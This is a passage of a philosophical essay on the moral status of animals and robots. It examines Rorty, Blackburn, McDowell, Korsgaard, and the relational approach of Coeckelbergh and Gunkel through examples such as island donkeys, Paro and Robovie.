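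But many sad stories make people crueller. Nationalists tell stories about what their enemies did to their grandparents, which can be moving, detailed and sometimes true. Rorty would prefer stories that widen sympathy to stories that narrow it, and he can say this without appealing to human nature. It also matters whether a story is accurate about the people in it. A novel about a grieving mother gives readers a reason to change how they treat women like her only if such women do grieve. Rorty can accept this, because he never denied that there are facts about grief, but it means that sentimental education depends on some of the same facts that the philosophers he wants it to replace rely on.

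Rorty also thinks people are more sympathetic when they feel safe. He attributes growing support for human rights partly to the increase in wealth, literacy and leisure over the last two centuries. He admits that this makes progress depend on powerful people being kind, and that this is unpleasant to believe. This view is also only partly true, since the enslaved people of Haiti won their freedom by fighting for it.

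### Rorty and the rights of animals

Animals can't fight for their rights or write novels about themselves, so Rorty's account of progress fits them better than it fits most humans. He says that people who are suffering often can't put it into words and that somebody else has to do this for them, which is always true of animals. He also notes that many other animals cherish their parents and children, as humans do. The campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals has used this similarity in an appeal to mothers. The actor Edie Falco describes how circus elephants suffer when trainers take their babies away, and asks mothers not to take their children to see the elephants.

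Some philosophers who write about animals have had similar doubts about principles. Brian Luke argues that people usually protest animal abuse out of compassion, not because they have noticed an inconsistency in how we treat animals and humans. Josephine Donovan and Carol Adams object that animal rights theories are too abstract and make animals seem too much like autonomous humans. Rorty's approach largely avoids these objections because it begins with particular creatures and what happens to them, and requires only small similarities. It could therefore appeal both to people who want rights for animals and to those who think talk of rights leaves out care.

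Defenders of animal rights also have reasons to be wary of Rorty. He says that nothing relevant to moral choice separates humans from animals except facts about culture, but he keeps returning to what makes humans special. In the lecture, he proposes that humans differ from other animals because they can feel for each other much more. That needn't count against pigs, since humans can extend some of this sympathy to them. But in *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity*, he considers extending our moral vocabulary to animals because they feel pain, and then prefers to emphasise humiliation, a kind of pain that he thinks only humans can suffer. He says there that a shared vulnerability to humiliation is the only social bond people need, which excludes pigs by basing the bond on a property that humans have and pigs lack.

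Rorty also imagines that animals turn out to carry a virus deadly to humans. He predicts that people would kill the animals, and that the idea of justice between species would suddenly become irrelevant. He may well be right about the killing. But people could kill the animals because they had no other way to survive, and still think the animals mattered. They would then have a reason to kill them painlessly, and to stop as soon as somebody developed a vaccine. If justice had really become irrelevant, they would have no such reason.

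The virus is an extreme case, but sympathy often fails in ordinary life too, and some of Rorty's critics argue that this is when people need principles and institutions. *Suffering, Sympathy, and Security* suggests combining his emphasis on sentiment with an analysis of who is responsible for what. A slaughterhouse inspector may feel nothing for pigs, whose faces are the wrong shape to evoke her sympathy, but she can still check that the stunning equipment works and stop the line if it doesn't.

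## Requiring fit without a mirror

Rorty rejects the mirror view, and with it the idea that sympathy for a creature should rest on an objective quality in it. Other philosophers reject the mirror view but still hold that a moral status can fit or fail to fit a pig. They deny only that someone who ascribes the right status is copying a moral fact that existed independently. If even one of their positions is coherent, the fifth step of the argument for the mirror view doesn't follow from the fourth. A correct status might have to fit its bearer's properties even if ascribing it correctly doesn't mirror a moral fact.

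Suppose islanders use donkeys to carry stone. They believe that donkeys feel nothing, so when a strap cuts into a donkey and it screams, they treat the noise like the squeak of a cart and grease the harness. Korsgaard (2011), in *Interacting with Animals*, calls this the Cartesian view, and explains that on this view nothing can really be good or bad for an animal in a way that matters morally. A visiting vet can fault the islanders' belief for being false, and she doesn't need moral facts to do so.

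Now suppose she convinces them. Some islanders pad the straps. The rest agree that the donkeys are in pain but carry on as before, because they don't think a donkey's pain is a reason to do anything. They no longer have a false belief about what donkeys feel. A moral realist will say they are missing a moral fact, but anyone who rejects the mirror view needs another account of their mistake.

### Voicing a stance

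Expressivists think that a moral sentence expresses an attitude. When the vet says that donkeys have moral status, she is taking a stance against ignoring their pain, not adding to her description of them, and she is ready to object to anyone who ignores it. Simon Blackburn is one of the best-known defenders of this view.

Blackburn denies that donkeys matter only because the vet cares about them. The vet is against ignoring an animal's pain anywhere, even where nobody minds, and she would say the same about an imagined world in which she had grown up not minding either. So she can say that donkeys would matter even if nobody thought so. If asked why they matter, she will point to their wounds rather than her own feelings. She therefore accepts that donkeys have their status because of what they feel, but she regards this "because" as part of her stance.

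An expressivist can treat supervenience as a rule about which moral attitudes may go together, a possibility the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises. The vet would break this rule if she objected to loading one donkey but not to putting the same load on its exact twin.

Not all attitudes have to follow such a rule. A man can be fond of only one of two identical mugs without being confused. Blackburn argues that moral attitudes must follow it because their purpose is to guide people's choices by features they can recognise. Someone loading the donkeys couldn't follow advice to spare one and not its twin if nothing distinguished them.

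### Blackburn's challenge to realists

Blackburn thinks that realists have much more trouble explaining supervenience. Let N be a complete description of a donkey in non-moral terms, including everything it feels. His argument then runs:

1. Understanding the words isn't enough to infer from N that the donkey has moral status.
2. Understanding the words is enough to see that two donkeys that are both N cannot differ in status.
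3. So the concepts allow a world in which every N donkey has status and a world in which none does, but they don't allow a mixed world, in which some do and some don't.
4. Realists cannot explain why the concepts forbid the mixed world.

The first premise seems right about the islanders. Someone who says that a man is unmarried but not a bachelor doesn't understand the word "bachelor", whereas the islanders may understand "moral status" perfectly well. But if status is a further property that N doesn't guarantee, it is puzzling that one donkey can't have it while its twin lacks it.

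Some realists reply with the strong version of supervenience, on which N donkeys have status in every possible world if they have it in ours. The absence of mixed worlds is no longer surprising. But this reply concerns what is possible, while the puzzle is about what someone can know just by understanding the words. Noonan (2020), in *Blackburn's Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism*, argues that critics have concentrated on the ban on mixed worlds, which Blackburn introduced later, and that their objections don't work against Blackburn's original challenge, which needs only the first two premises.

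Noonan still thinks a realist can meet it by treating the names of moral properties as descriptive names of natural properties. A descriptive name refers to whatever fits a description. For example, a detective might find a burglar's blood on a broken window and call his blood group "group X" before the lab tests it. She already knows that two people with the same blood group must both be in group X or both be outside it. But if she reads that a suspect is O negative, she can't tell from this alone whether he is in group X. If "moral status" works like "group X", both of Blackburn's premises are true and neither is mysterious.

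Only realists who think that moral status *is* a natural property, such as the capacity to suffer, can give this reply. They also have to say which description picks out that property. If the description is "whatever makes a creature's pain count", it contains a moral notion, and Blackburn can ask about that notion instead. Realists who think that status is something beyond any natural property need a different answer. *Supervenience and moral realism* (1994) offers three, the first of which is that supervenience needs no explanation. This answer is awkward for realists because their opponents can explain supervenience, though explanations do have to stop somewhere.

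Expressivists also face a well-known problem, raised by Peter Geach, that people use moral sentences without voicing any attitude. Someone who says "if donkeys have moral status, so do mules" takes no stance on donkeys. Blackburn replies, roughly, that the speaker objects to a combination of attitudes, namely caring about donkeys while ignoring mules. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply can account for all the ways people reason with moral sentences. If it can, expressivism is coherent, and one can require fit without accepting the mirror view.

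But expressivism gives the vet little to say to the unmoved islanders. They load all their donkeys alike, so they aren't being inconsistent. She can say that they are wrong and that her view is true, but by "true" she means little more than that she stands by it, and they can say the same of theirs. An expressivist will answer that nobody can judge between them without taking some stance, and that the wounds give the vet good reason for hers.

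By this point, the vet agrees with nearly everything a moral realist says. She says that donkeys matter, that this is true, and that it was true before she landed on the island. But she and the realist explain her judgement differently. The realist thinks she judges as she does partly because donkeys have moral status. The expressivist explains her judgement by the donkeys' pain and her response to it, without mentioning a moral fact.

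### Meriting concern

John McDowell and David Wiggins think that there is more for the vet to see. McDowell compares moral qualities with colours. One can't explain what redness is without mentioning how red things look to people, but a tomato is still red in a closed cupboard. In the same way, Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, describes McDowell's proposal as treating moral qualities as dispositions "to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents". Applied to moral status, this gives:

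*x* has moral status if and only if *x* merits concern for its own sake.

The choice of "merits" over "elicits" in the formula matters, and *McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism* discusses the contrast. The donkeys elicit no concern from the unmoved islanders, but they may still merit it. An adder merits fear even when an unafraid toddler reaches out to stroke it.

The adder merits fear because it has venom, and we can say this without mentioning fear in the explanation. It is much harder to say what funny things have in common without mentioning amusement. They include puns, pratfalls and well-timed silences, and someone who never found anything funny would struggle to see why they belong together. Wiggins thinks that a property like funniness and the response to it are made for each other, so neither can be explained before the other. According to a Japanese summary of his essay *A Sensible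 Subjectivism?*, he wants to keep a kind of subjectivism while avoiding excessive relativism, and bases his theory on people's sensibility to the properties of objects.

Moral status may be more like being funny than being venomous. The vet might object to a cut from a strap, to hours without water, and to keeping a donkey away from all other donkeys. Someone who cares about donkeys can extend the list to new cases, such as a stall too narrow to lie down in, while someone who doesn't care might memorise the list and have no idea how to continue it.

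This looks circular. If we explain a thing's status by the concern it merits, and then say that it merits concern because it has status, we have explained very little. McDowell and Wiggins accept a circle because they aren't trying to reduce moral properties to anything else. The circle can still be informative, since it shows that status and concern are connected. But it doesn't help the vet convince an islander who says that donkeys merit no concern.

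Much then depends on who counts as an "appropriate agent". If it is anyone who is normal in his own community, the islanders are appropriate agents at home, and they are right about the donkeys. If it is someone who gives donkeys the concern they merit, we must know what concern donkeys merit before we can identify an appropriate agent. In a thesis on McDowell, Patkowski argues that McDowell can answer the worry that his theory might prevent people in one society from meaningfully condemning another's practices.

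A related problem comes from J. L. Mackie, who argued that objective values would be very strange, because recognising one would have to move a person to act. McDowell wants to answer Mackie and keep realism about values, but López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, thinks that neither of two readings of McDowell's response achieves both. One preserves realism but leaves Mackie's argument unanswered, while the other answers Mackie but endangers realism.

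We can see the difficulty by imagining that everyone becomes like the unmoved islanders. If value depends on how people *actually* respond now, the donkeys would keep their status in that world, just as tomatoes would still be red if everyone went colour-blind. But their status would then move nobody, and López de Sa argues that defenders of such a view have no reply to Mackie. If value depends instead on how people in the imagined world respond, it could hardly fail to move them, but the donkeys would lose their status.

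McDowell replies that someone who defends objective values doesn't need "the crazy idea" that such values affect the desires of people who are blind to them. This seems right, since a tomato's colour makes no difference to a man who can't see it. But a colour-blind man can find out that he is missing something, because other people keep picking out the ripe tomatoes and he can check by tasting them. The vet seems to lack a similar test, since it is hard to think of one that the islanders would fail.

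On McDowell's view, the islanders know about the pain but fail to see that it calls for them to help. This brings back much of the mirror view. *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency* (2005) reads him as holding that moral judgements both represent moral facts and motivate people to act. He rejects the idea that these facts have nothing to do with human sensibility. The donkeys' status doesn't depend on what the islanders think of it, but a creature incapable of concern couldn't understand that status. So whether McDowell accepts the mirror view depends on how much independence from human sensibility it requires.

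### Korsgaard's claim on behalf of animals

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls claims such as "whatever can suffer has moral status" "bridge-claims", because they connect a natural category with a moral one. In *Kantian Ethics, Animals, and the Law*, Korsgaard (2013) argues that they cause trouble whether we take them as factual or as moral. If it is a natural fact that every creature that feels pain has moral status, we seem to have derived an "ought" from an "is". If the claim is that people *ought* to treat every such creature as having status, we still need to know why.

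Aquinas could avoid this problem because he thought animals exist for human use, and this purpose is supposed to be both a fact about what they are and a guide to how people may treat them. Korsgaard follows Kant in denying that anyone can know that nature has purposes of this kind. She also denies that we have any special insight into which beings have intrinsic value. Even if we had such insight, we couldn't learn from it how to treat them. People might value a prince as they value a precious object, and guard him carefully without ever letting him do what he chose.

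Her solution is to treat the bridge-claim as a claim in the sense in which someone claims a piece of land. It is a demand that people make on themselves and each other. Some demands are arbitrary, but she argues that nobody who acts for reasons can avoid making this one:

1. A rational person can pursue an end only if she takes it to be good absolutely, meaning worth pursuing from any point of view.
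2. The things she wants are, in themselves, at most good *for her*.
3. So in pursuing them, she claims that what is good for her is good absolutely.
4. She makes this claim simply as a being for whom things can be good or bad.
5. Other animals are also beings for whom things can be good or bad.
6. So she is committed to treating what is good for them as good absolutely.

Korsgaard explains the first premise with the example of a vegetable garden. If a woman decides to grow vegetables but will weed only when she feels like it, she hasn't really decided anything. To choose the garden, she has to think that it will still be worth weeding on days when she would rather stay indoors.

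Kant agreed that people regard themselves as ends in themselves, but thought that only rational beings have this standing, because only they can make moral laws. Korsgaard replies in *Fellow Creatures* (2004) that a law can protect those who had no part in making it. If only men can vote, but they guarantee free speech to everyone, a woman can still demand that a man stop silencing her. Similarly, only rational beings can demand that nobody torture them, but they make this demand partly because torture would be bad for them as animals.

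Korsgaard's view gives the vet more to say to the unmoved islanders than expressivism does. Suppose a block of stone falls on an islander's foot, and he shouts for someone to lift it. He expects the others to treat his pain as a reason to help, and he isn't thinking of his ability to reason. If he then ignores a donkey with a crushed foot, he goes back on the claim he made for himself. If Korsgaard is right, his own choices commit him to helping the donkey, even if he has never cared about donkeys.

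Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021), objects that everyone can recognise something as good without having any reason to pursue it, because they may recognise only that it would be good for anyone in the same position. Two tennis players can each see that winning would be good for the other without having a reason to lose. Korsgaard's garden example doesn't answer this objection. The gardener needs her future self to go on caring about the vegetables, but it doesn't follow that her neighbour has to care about them.

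A member of the audience at Korsgaard's 2004 lecture questioned the fourth premise, suggesting that perhaps people value only the animal nature of *rational* beings. Korsgaard replies with a test that Allan Gibbard suggested to her. In it, you are about to lose your reason and can decide now whether somebody will torture you afterwards. Hardly anyone would say that the torture won't matter.

The islander might agree that it would matter, but only because the victim would be *him*. Korsgaard replies that if his pain counts simply because it is his, he has given nobody else a reason to care about it, and he can't expect help with the stone. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people owe each other help because their pain matters, but it is less effective against an islander who thinks they owe it because they have all agreed to help each other, since donkeys took no part in that agreement.

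*Qu'est-ce qu'un constructiviste peut dire sur la question animale* takes the criticism further, arguing that Korsgaard's method goes beyond what a coherent constructivism allows. It recommends a Humean version, on which reasons depend on what people actually value. Most islanders probably value something that gives them a reason to care about donkeys. A boy may have a favourite donkey, for instance, and his father may hate cruelty to dogs. But on this version, an islander who valued nothing of the sort would be making no mistake.

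Korsgaard still requires status to fit the animal. In her 2004 lecture, she suggests that perhaps we should treat every kind of thing according to "the kinds of good and bads to which it is subject", and she is even tempted to include plants. But she denies that greater capacities should bring higher status. Korsgaard (2022) explains in *Précis of fellow creatures* that whatever is important must be important *to* someone, so there is no point of view from which to rank the creatures to whom things are important. Music isn't good for a donkey that can't appreciate it, and the donkey's life is no worse without it.

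Korsgaard also denies that a creature is a collection of properties. On her view, an infant is a human being at an early stage of life, not a separate, non-rational kind of being, so arguments from species overlap compare the wrong things. For her, what matters is how a creature functions as a whole, and human functioning includes reasoning even when illness or injury prevents it. This is still a view about what the creature is, and McMahan could ask, as he asks Cohen, why the way a human *should* function affects the status of a human who will never function that way.

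Korsgaard intends her account to avoid the mirror-of-nature view. She writes, "Animal nature is an end-in-itself, because our own legislation makes it so." On her view, there was no moral fact about the donkey for the islander to miss. But if her argument works, he and everyone else who acts for reasons are committed to helping it, whether or not they think so. That fact doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, although it is about what people who value things are committed to.

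Korsgaard's account of value gives some reason to locate the moral fact in the animal after all. She says that there is value in the world because there are beings who matter to themselves, in the sense that they experience and pursue their own good. Dinosaurs presumably did this long before anyone made moral laws. If mattering to itself was enough to make an injured dinosaur's pain count at the time, people who now say that it counted are acknowledging something that was already so, as the mirror view holds. If it wasn't enough, the pain was bad for the dinosaur but gave nobody a reason for anything until rational beings existed. Korsgaard could reply that the laws people make now also cover creatures that died before there were any people. A realist will think that the pain already counted when the dinosaur felt it.

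## The relational critique, and whether it still relies on properties

Korsgaard and the realist disagree about whether a dinosaur's pain counted before there were any people, but both start from what the dinosaur felt. Coeckelbergh thinks this is the wrong place to start. He thinks philosophers who first establish what a creature is and then work out how to treat it are asking a question they can't answer and neglecting the one people face every day, how to live with the creature. He raises two doubts about the properties approach, and a further objection that would stand even if someone resolved both.

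### Two doubts about knowledge

Suppose a woman wants to know whether her goldfish matters for its own sake. On the properties approach, she should find out whether it has the relevant property, say the capacity to suffer. She can see the fish gulping at the surface, but not what this is like for the fish, if it is like anything. Coeckelbergh says we can never be certain about the inner states of other entities, so she can't be certain that the goldfish can suffer.

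Even if someone could be certain that goldfish suffer, they would still need the principle that whatever suffers has moral status. Coeckelbergh doubts that anyone can be certain of that principle either, since there is no "Book of Values" in which to look it up. He thinks it is especially hard to be sure about new kinds of thing, such as robots. Because both premises are open to doubt, so is the conclusion that goldfish have moral status.

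Swart answers the second doubt by pointing out that utilitarians and defenders of rights do explain why their favoured properties matter. People may reject these explanations, but Swart complains that Coeckelbergh dismisses them without examining them. On the first doubt, Swart thinks that any theory is hard to apply, including a relational one. The woman may have a significant relationship with her own goldfish, but it is less clear whether she has one with the goldfish in her dentist's waiting room, or with the fish downstream of the drain where she empties her paint.

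The two doubts also show less than they seem to, because they are only about certainty. A doctor who isn't certain that a rash is measles may still tell the parents to keep the child at home. Steve Torrance, commenting on Coeckelbergh's book at a conference in Birmingham in 2012, remarked that this way of framing the problem is itself Cartesian. Descartes tried to doubt everything except his own thinking, and only someone with his standards would expect knowledge of a goldfish to be certain. Coeckelbergh accepts the remark and says that he has defeated the properties approach on its own terms, but now has to explain what people *do* know about other creatures.

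Coeckelbergh answers that people already know a good deal about the creatures they live with. Most of this knowledge is tacit: they have it but can't put it into words. The woman may see at once that her goldfish is unwell and be unable to say how she can tell. Coeckelbergh calls this "knowledge-in-relation", and thinks that someone who has it doesn't need to bridge a gap between herself and the creature. He wants philosophers to talk to the people who design robots and use them every day, and not to discount what they know because it is tacit.

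This is good advice, but by accepting Torrance's remark, Coeckelbergh gives up most of his first doubt. If people can know a creature without being certain about it, then philosophers who look for properties don't need certainty either. And the woman tacitly knows that the fish is *unwell*, which is a fact about the fish. She could be wrong, and a vet could discover that the fish is fine and the pump is broken. Living with animals can also give people reasons to deceive themselves. A farmer who has kept hens in cages for forty years knows far more about hens than most philosophers, but he may be a poor judge of whether they mind the cages.

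### Letting behaviour decide

Danaher's ethical behaviourism offers another answer to the first doubt by treating behaviour as sufficient evidence. Danaher doesn't go as far as some philosophers once did in holding that being in pain simply *is* being disposed to wince, cry out and so on.

Danaher adds a rule for comparing entities. Suppose people believe they have duties to dogs because dogs yelp and pull away when hurt. If a robot does this as consistently as dogs do, people must either accept the same duties to the robot or stop relying on this behaviour for dogs. If they stop, he expects them to rely on some other behaviour instead, and the rule will apply to that too.

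Behaviour can mislead, but Danaher thinks that only more behaviour can expose the deception. If a man limps into his friend's office complaining about his leg, and the next day she sees him running up and down the street, she has good reason to think he was lying. She doesn't have to look inside him to reach that conclusion.

In *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, Köhler (2023) doubts that behaviour can settle moral status without a theory of the mind. He uses a case that philosophers call Blockhead. A woman can distinguish only finitely many things that could happen to her, so in principle someone could list them all, together with her response to each. Her Blockhead twin has this list on a chip, looks up her response to whatever happens, and does the same. If a boulder were about to crush one of them, hardly anyone would hesitate to save the woman.

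Danaher can reply that the chip works nothing like a brain, since he counts the workings of the brain as behaviour. So Köhler adapts a second case from Ned Block, in which every adult on earth gets a phone and instructions about whom to call and when, so that each does the job of one neuron. Together they run a robot that behaves much as a human would. Someone who thinks this "Global Brain" has a mind will be horrified at the idea of shutting it down, while someone who thinks it is only a huge number of people making phone calls will shut it down at once to save a human life, even if they agree about everything it does. Köhler infers that people's views about moral status tend to follow their views about which things have minds, and that ethical behaviourism is plausible only if things that behave and work alike have similar minds.

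Behaviour can still be good evidence of pain. If a dog won't put weight on its leg, we don't need a theory of the mind before we call a vet. But a yelp is evidence of pain because of what normally produces it, so a recording of a yelp played by a toy dog isn't evidence that the toy is in pain. Danaher would say that the toy fails further tests, which is true, but people know which tests to run only because they have some idea of what pain is and what causes it.

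Ethical behaviourism also doesn't resolve the second doubt. It could give the woman reason to think that her goldfish probably suffers, but not that suffering matters. Danaher avoids this problem by starting from beings that people already agree have moral status. A slave-owner who thinks that his neighbours have full moral status, for example, has no good reason to deny it to the people he enslaves, since they behave just as his neighbours do. But someone who didn't think that anybody's suffering mattered would have nothing to compare the goldfish with.

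### Knowing that it is a machine

Even if someone answered both doubts, Coeckelbergh thinks a gap would remain between how people reason about a thing and how they experience it. An old man might tell his daughter that Paro, the robot seal, is a machine with a battery, and then ask her to keep her voice down because it is asleep. It would be no use asking him "Don't you know this is a machine?", because he does know.

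Köhler describes an experiment that shows how quickly this gap can appear. Children aged between nine and fifteen spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. They chatted with it and played a game, and it asked them for a hug. Then an adult came in and ordered the robot into a closet. The robot, which somebody in another room was controlling, protested that the closet was dark and lonely. Köhler thinks that a child would plausibly feel distress at this, and that people who watch the videos are likely to feel some too, even if they know that a person was controlling the robot.

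Coeckelbergh explains the gap by the way people live. Modern Western culture divides the world into humans, who matter morally, and things, which don't, so people who think about robots in general call them mere machines. But the old man lives with a particular robot, perhaps in a nursing home where the staff encourage him or make fun of him, and that life shapes his response. Coeckelbergh thinks that if people came to talk differently about robots and include them in their social world, they might also reason differently about them.

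This may well be right, but the properties approach isn't meant to explain how people behave, just as arithmetic isn't meant to explain why diners make mistakes when they split a bill. It would be a more serious problem if the old man really owed Paro some quiet even though Paro lacked every relevant property. His kindness is harmless and may do him good, but these facts about him don't show that he owes the robot anything.

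The Robovie case also suggests that people don't treat their first response as final. Köhler expects that anyone who sees the remote control will judge that Robovie doesn't matter for its own sake, even if some of the feeling remains. Coeckelbergh could say that they judge this way only because their culture is obsessed with separating humans from machines. This is hard to rule out. But suppose a woman is talking gently to what sounds like a crying child behind a locked door, and then finds only a tape recorder there. She wouldn't need to have grown up in such a culture to stop talking to it.

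### No bare body to dress

Coeckelbergh's emphasis on how people live also explains why he doubts that anyone ever encounters a being apart from the role it has in human life. People already know a rabbit as a pet, a test subject, a garden pest or a dish on a menu by the time they wonder about its moral status.

Language partly shapes how an entity appears to people. Coeckelbergh says that someone who calls a robot "it" or "a machine" has already taken a moral stance, and that even the word "animal" is an abstraction that wrongs the particular creature. In joint work that Danaher discusses, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel add that people bring an animal into their moral circle by naming it and letting it live in the house. Coeckelbergh uses Wittgenstein's phrase "form of life" for the whole set of words, habits, tools and beliefs that people grow up with and that shapes how things appear to them.

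Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers tend to leave out what they know from living with animals. Jacques Derrida wrote about standing naked in front of his cat and wondering how she looked at him. Donna Haraway, who writes about encounters between humans and animals, was prepared to believe that Derrida greeted the cat politely every morning, but she thought it a pity that this did not influence his published philosophy. Coeckelbergh wants similar attention paid to what happens between a particular person and a particular robot.

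He is right that everyone who meets a rabbit brings words and habits to the encounter. A gardener who calls the rabbit a pest has already partly decided how to treat it. But it doesn't follow that the rabbit has no properties of its own, since a broken leg will hurt it whether it is a pest in the lettuce bed or a pet in a hutch.

### Conditions of possibility

The two doubts also explain why Coeckelbergh warns against simply replacing properties with relations. If a rabbit has moral status because a family looks after it, we can still ask how we know that the family stands in the right relation to it and that this relation confers status. The theory might also clash with how people experience the rabbit, as he thinks the properties approach does.

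Coeckelbergh therefore asks what has to be in place for a thing to *appear* to have moral status, rather than what moral status is. Gunkel calls this approach "transcendental" in Kant's sense because of that change of question. Someone might similarly ask how people came to display and judge paintings, rather than whether a painting is beautiful. Coeckelbergh's conditions include language, social life, technology, religion and the places where people and animals meet. He doesn't intend this as a new moral ontology, meaning a better description of what there is in the moral world. Accordingly, he makes no claim about whether robots have moral status, though he doubts that relations with them will ever become fully ethical.

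This makes his view easier to accept, but also less of a threat to the fit requirement. Astronomy is possible only because people have telescopes and mathematics, yet Jupiter had moons before there were astronomers. Similarly, someone could accept everything Coeckelbergh says about how people come to ascribe moral status and still hold that an ascription has to fit the rabbit. To reject this, he would have to say that there is nothing about the rabbit for an ascription to get right. He comes close to saying this when he writes that moral standing is not an "objective" property "out there". But this is a claim about what moral standing is, so it looks like part of the kind of theory he says he isn't offering.

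Ted Benton found a related problem when he reviewed Coeckelbergh's *Growing Moral Relations*. The book sometimes uses "form of life" to mean something that must be in place before anyone can have moral thoughts, and sometimes to mean arrangements that vary between societies and that an anthropologist could describe. In the second sense, people can study their form of life and may find that they don't all share one. Benton mentions pet dogs, hens in intensive farms, hunted foxes and birds that people feed through the winter. Even one person may treat similar animals differently, by feeding wild birds and eating chicken.

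People can criticise contradictions like this, but Coeckelbergh doubts that criticism alone can achieve much. He thinks that moral relations have to grow, and that nobody can just declare who belongs to the moral community. Benton objects that this does not address how urgent some of these problems are. Coeckelbergh also claims that people lack ethical experience more than theory, and so need to experiment with ways of living. Swart similarly worries that people who do this may learn that something was valuable only after it has gone for ever. For example, a council that drains a marsh as an experiment may not be able to bring back the newts that lived there.

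### Responding first

Gunkel, drawing on Levinas, puts more weight than Coeckelbergh on how people respond to others. In their joint chapter, the two say that moral philosophers usually derive an "ought" from an "is", by establishing what a thing is and then inferring how people should treat it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reverse this order, arguing that people first respond to a creature as someone who matters or as something that doesn't, and afterwards "find" the properties that seem to justify their response.

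People often decide how to treat an animal first and attribute properties to it afterwards. A family might take in a stray dog because it is standing in the rain, and within a week be telling visitors how intelligent it is. If it had been a rat, they might have put down poison and said that rats don't feel much. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, thinks Gunkel is probably right that people don't typically attribute non-moral properties first and then reason their way to moral consideration.

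However, we can't tell whether a justification is good from whether people found it before or after they formed the belief. A mathematician may guess that a theorem is true and find the proof ten years later, but her guess didn't make it true. The family may have taken in the dog without thinking about its mind and still be right that it has one. And people who look for properties afterwards don't always find what they want. If the family's daughter keeps a pet rat, it may become hard to believe that rats don't feel much.

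Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also make the stronger claim that we are already "called upon and obligated" to respond to another thing before we know anything about what it is. Suppose a man hears a cry from a ditch. He should go and look before he knows whether it comes from a child, a fox or a talking doll, because it *might* come from a creature in distress. He can walk on if he finds a doll, but not if he finds a child. So his obligation to look depends on what could be in the ditch, even though he doesn't need to know what is there.

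The chapter also says moral status rests on "objectively observable, extrinsic social relationships". This would help with the first doubt, since it is easier to check whether a dog lives in someone's house than whether it is happy there. But living in someone's house is a relational property of the dog, like those Delon allows. The second doubt therefore applies, because we can ask why living in a house should give a dog any moral status. This is the kind of theory Coeckelbergh warned against.

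### The grasshopper and the dog

Critics of the relational approach argue that it still relies on properties. Benton first challenges the idea that relations are prior to the things they relate, which Coeckelbergh takes from the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott. Following Bertrand Russell, Benton finds this incoherent because a relation needs things to stand in it. Marriage turns two people into spouses, but there had to be two people to marry. Benton agrees that things change when they enter new relations, but thinks this makes sense only if they remain the same things throughout.

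He then compares a grasshopper with a dog. He thinks both matter morally, but in different ways, because people can have different relations with each. A dog can learn its name, wait at the door and sulk when its owner packs a suitcase. Nobody can have that sort of relationship with a grasshopper, however patient they are. Benton thinks this has something to do with what dogs and grasshoppers are like in themselves. His reasoning can be set out as follows:

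1. How people should treat a creature depends partly on the relations they can have with it.
2. The relations they can have with it depend partly on its intrinsic properties.
3. So how people should treat a creature depends partly on its intrinsic properties.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote other critics who make similar objections. Henrik Skaug Sætra calls relationalism "a camouflaged variety of the properties-based approach", because the properties of others determine how we relate to them. Abootaleb Safdari argues that Coeckelbergh's version is superficial and risks returning to the properties-based approach it was meant to avoid. Despite his concession about the order in which people think, Nyholm maintains that mental properties still play an important role in determining which treatment is morally appropriate.

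Sætra's objection is weaker than Nyholm's. The word "determine" is too strong, since two rabbits with the same properties can be a pet and a pest. Even when a property does affect how people relate to a creature, it may not justify anything. Adults may fuss more over a pretty baby than a plain one, but prettiness isn't the reason to feed it. A similar caution applies to the first line of Benton's argument, because some relations people can have with an animal, such as owning or frightening it, may not affect what they owe it. Nyholm avoids the problem by asking what makes a way of treating a creature appropriate, and not just what causes it.

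Benton also uses one of Coeckelbergh's own remarks against him. Virtue ethics judges actions by the character they express, so a virtue ethicist may say that kicking a dog is wrong because it is cruel, and cruelty is a vice. Coeckelbergh finds this incomplete, because whether we treat another being rightly must be "at least partly related to something about that entity". For the dog, this presumably has to do with how much a kick hurts.

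This remark is very close to the fit requirement, and it is hard to see how Coeckelbergh can keep the remark. If what matters morally is how the dog appears to people, which depends on their language and form of life, then he too seems to be looking at the people instead of the dog. He could reply that how a dog appears is still something about the dog, but Robovie's loneliness was also a matter of how Robovie appeared. The remark counts against virtue ethics only if "something about that entity" includes more than the impression the entity makes. Swart notices that Coeckelbergh relies on facts beyond such impressions elsewhere in the book, for example when he says that animals, unlike humans, cannot feel hope.

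### Properties in a new role

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that their critics have misunderstood them. They want to change the role of properties, not get rid of them. They quote Joshua Gellers, who points out that Coeckelbergh had already left room for "properties-as-they-appear-to-us" within a social setting. Coeckelbergh took this line even before *Growing Moral Relations*. *Towards a social-relational approach* proposes that we require experience of a thing's features as they appear in a concrete relation, rather than certain knowledge of its real features.

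They then reverse Sætra's accusation and argue that the properties approach is a camouflaged form of relationalism, because the properties that philosophers treat as the cause of moral respect are really an effect of it. They add that we have access only to how a thing appears relative to us, never to what it is in itself. In their view, we project our idea of what it is in itself onto it afterwards.

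This is a fair reply to anyone who thought that relationalists couldn't mention a dog's intelligence. It also partly answers Sætra, because both sides can agree that properties and relations affect each other and still disagree about which comes first. It doesn't answer Nyholm. Suppose a girl carries her pet rabbit round the house. It sits still in her arms, so she thinks it is content. She has named it, it sleeps in her bedroom and she loves it. Then she reads that rabbits often freeze when they are frightened. She puts it down, and from then on she sits on the floor and waits for it to come to her.

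Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can say that the rabbit first appeared content and later appeared frightened. But this doesn't explain why the girl was right to change how she treated it. The obvious explanation is that it had been frightened all along. They might object that nobody has access to the rabbit as it is in itself. But the same would be true of roofs, and people can still find out that a roof is leaking. The girl can find out that the rabbit is afraid in the same sense.

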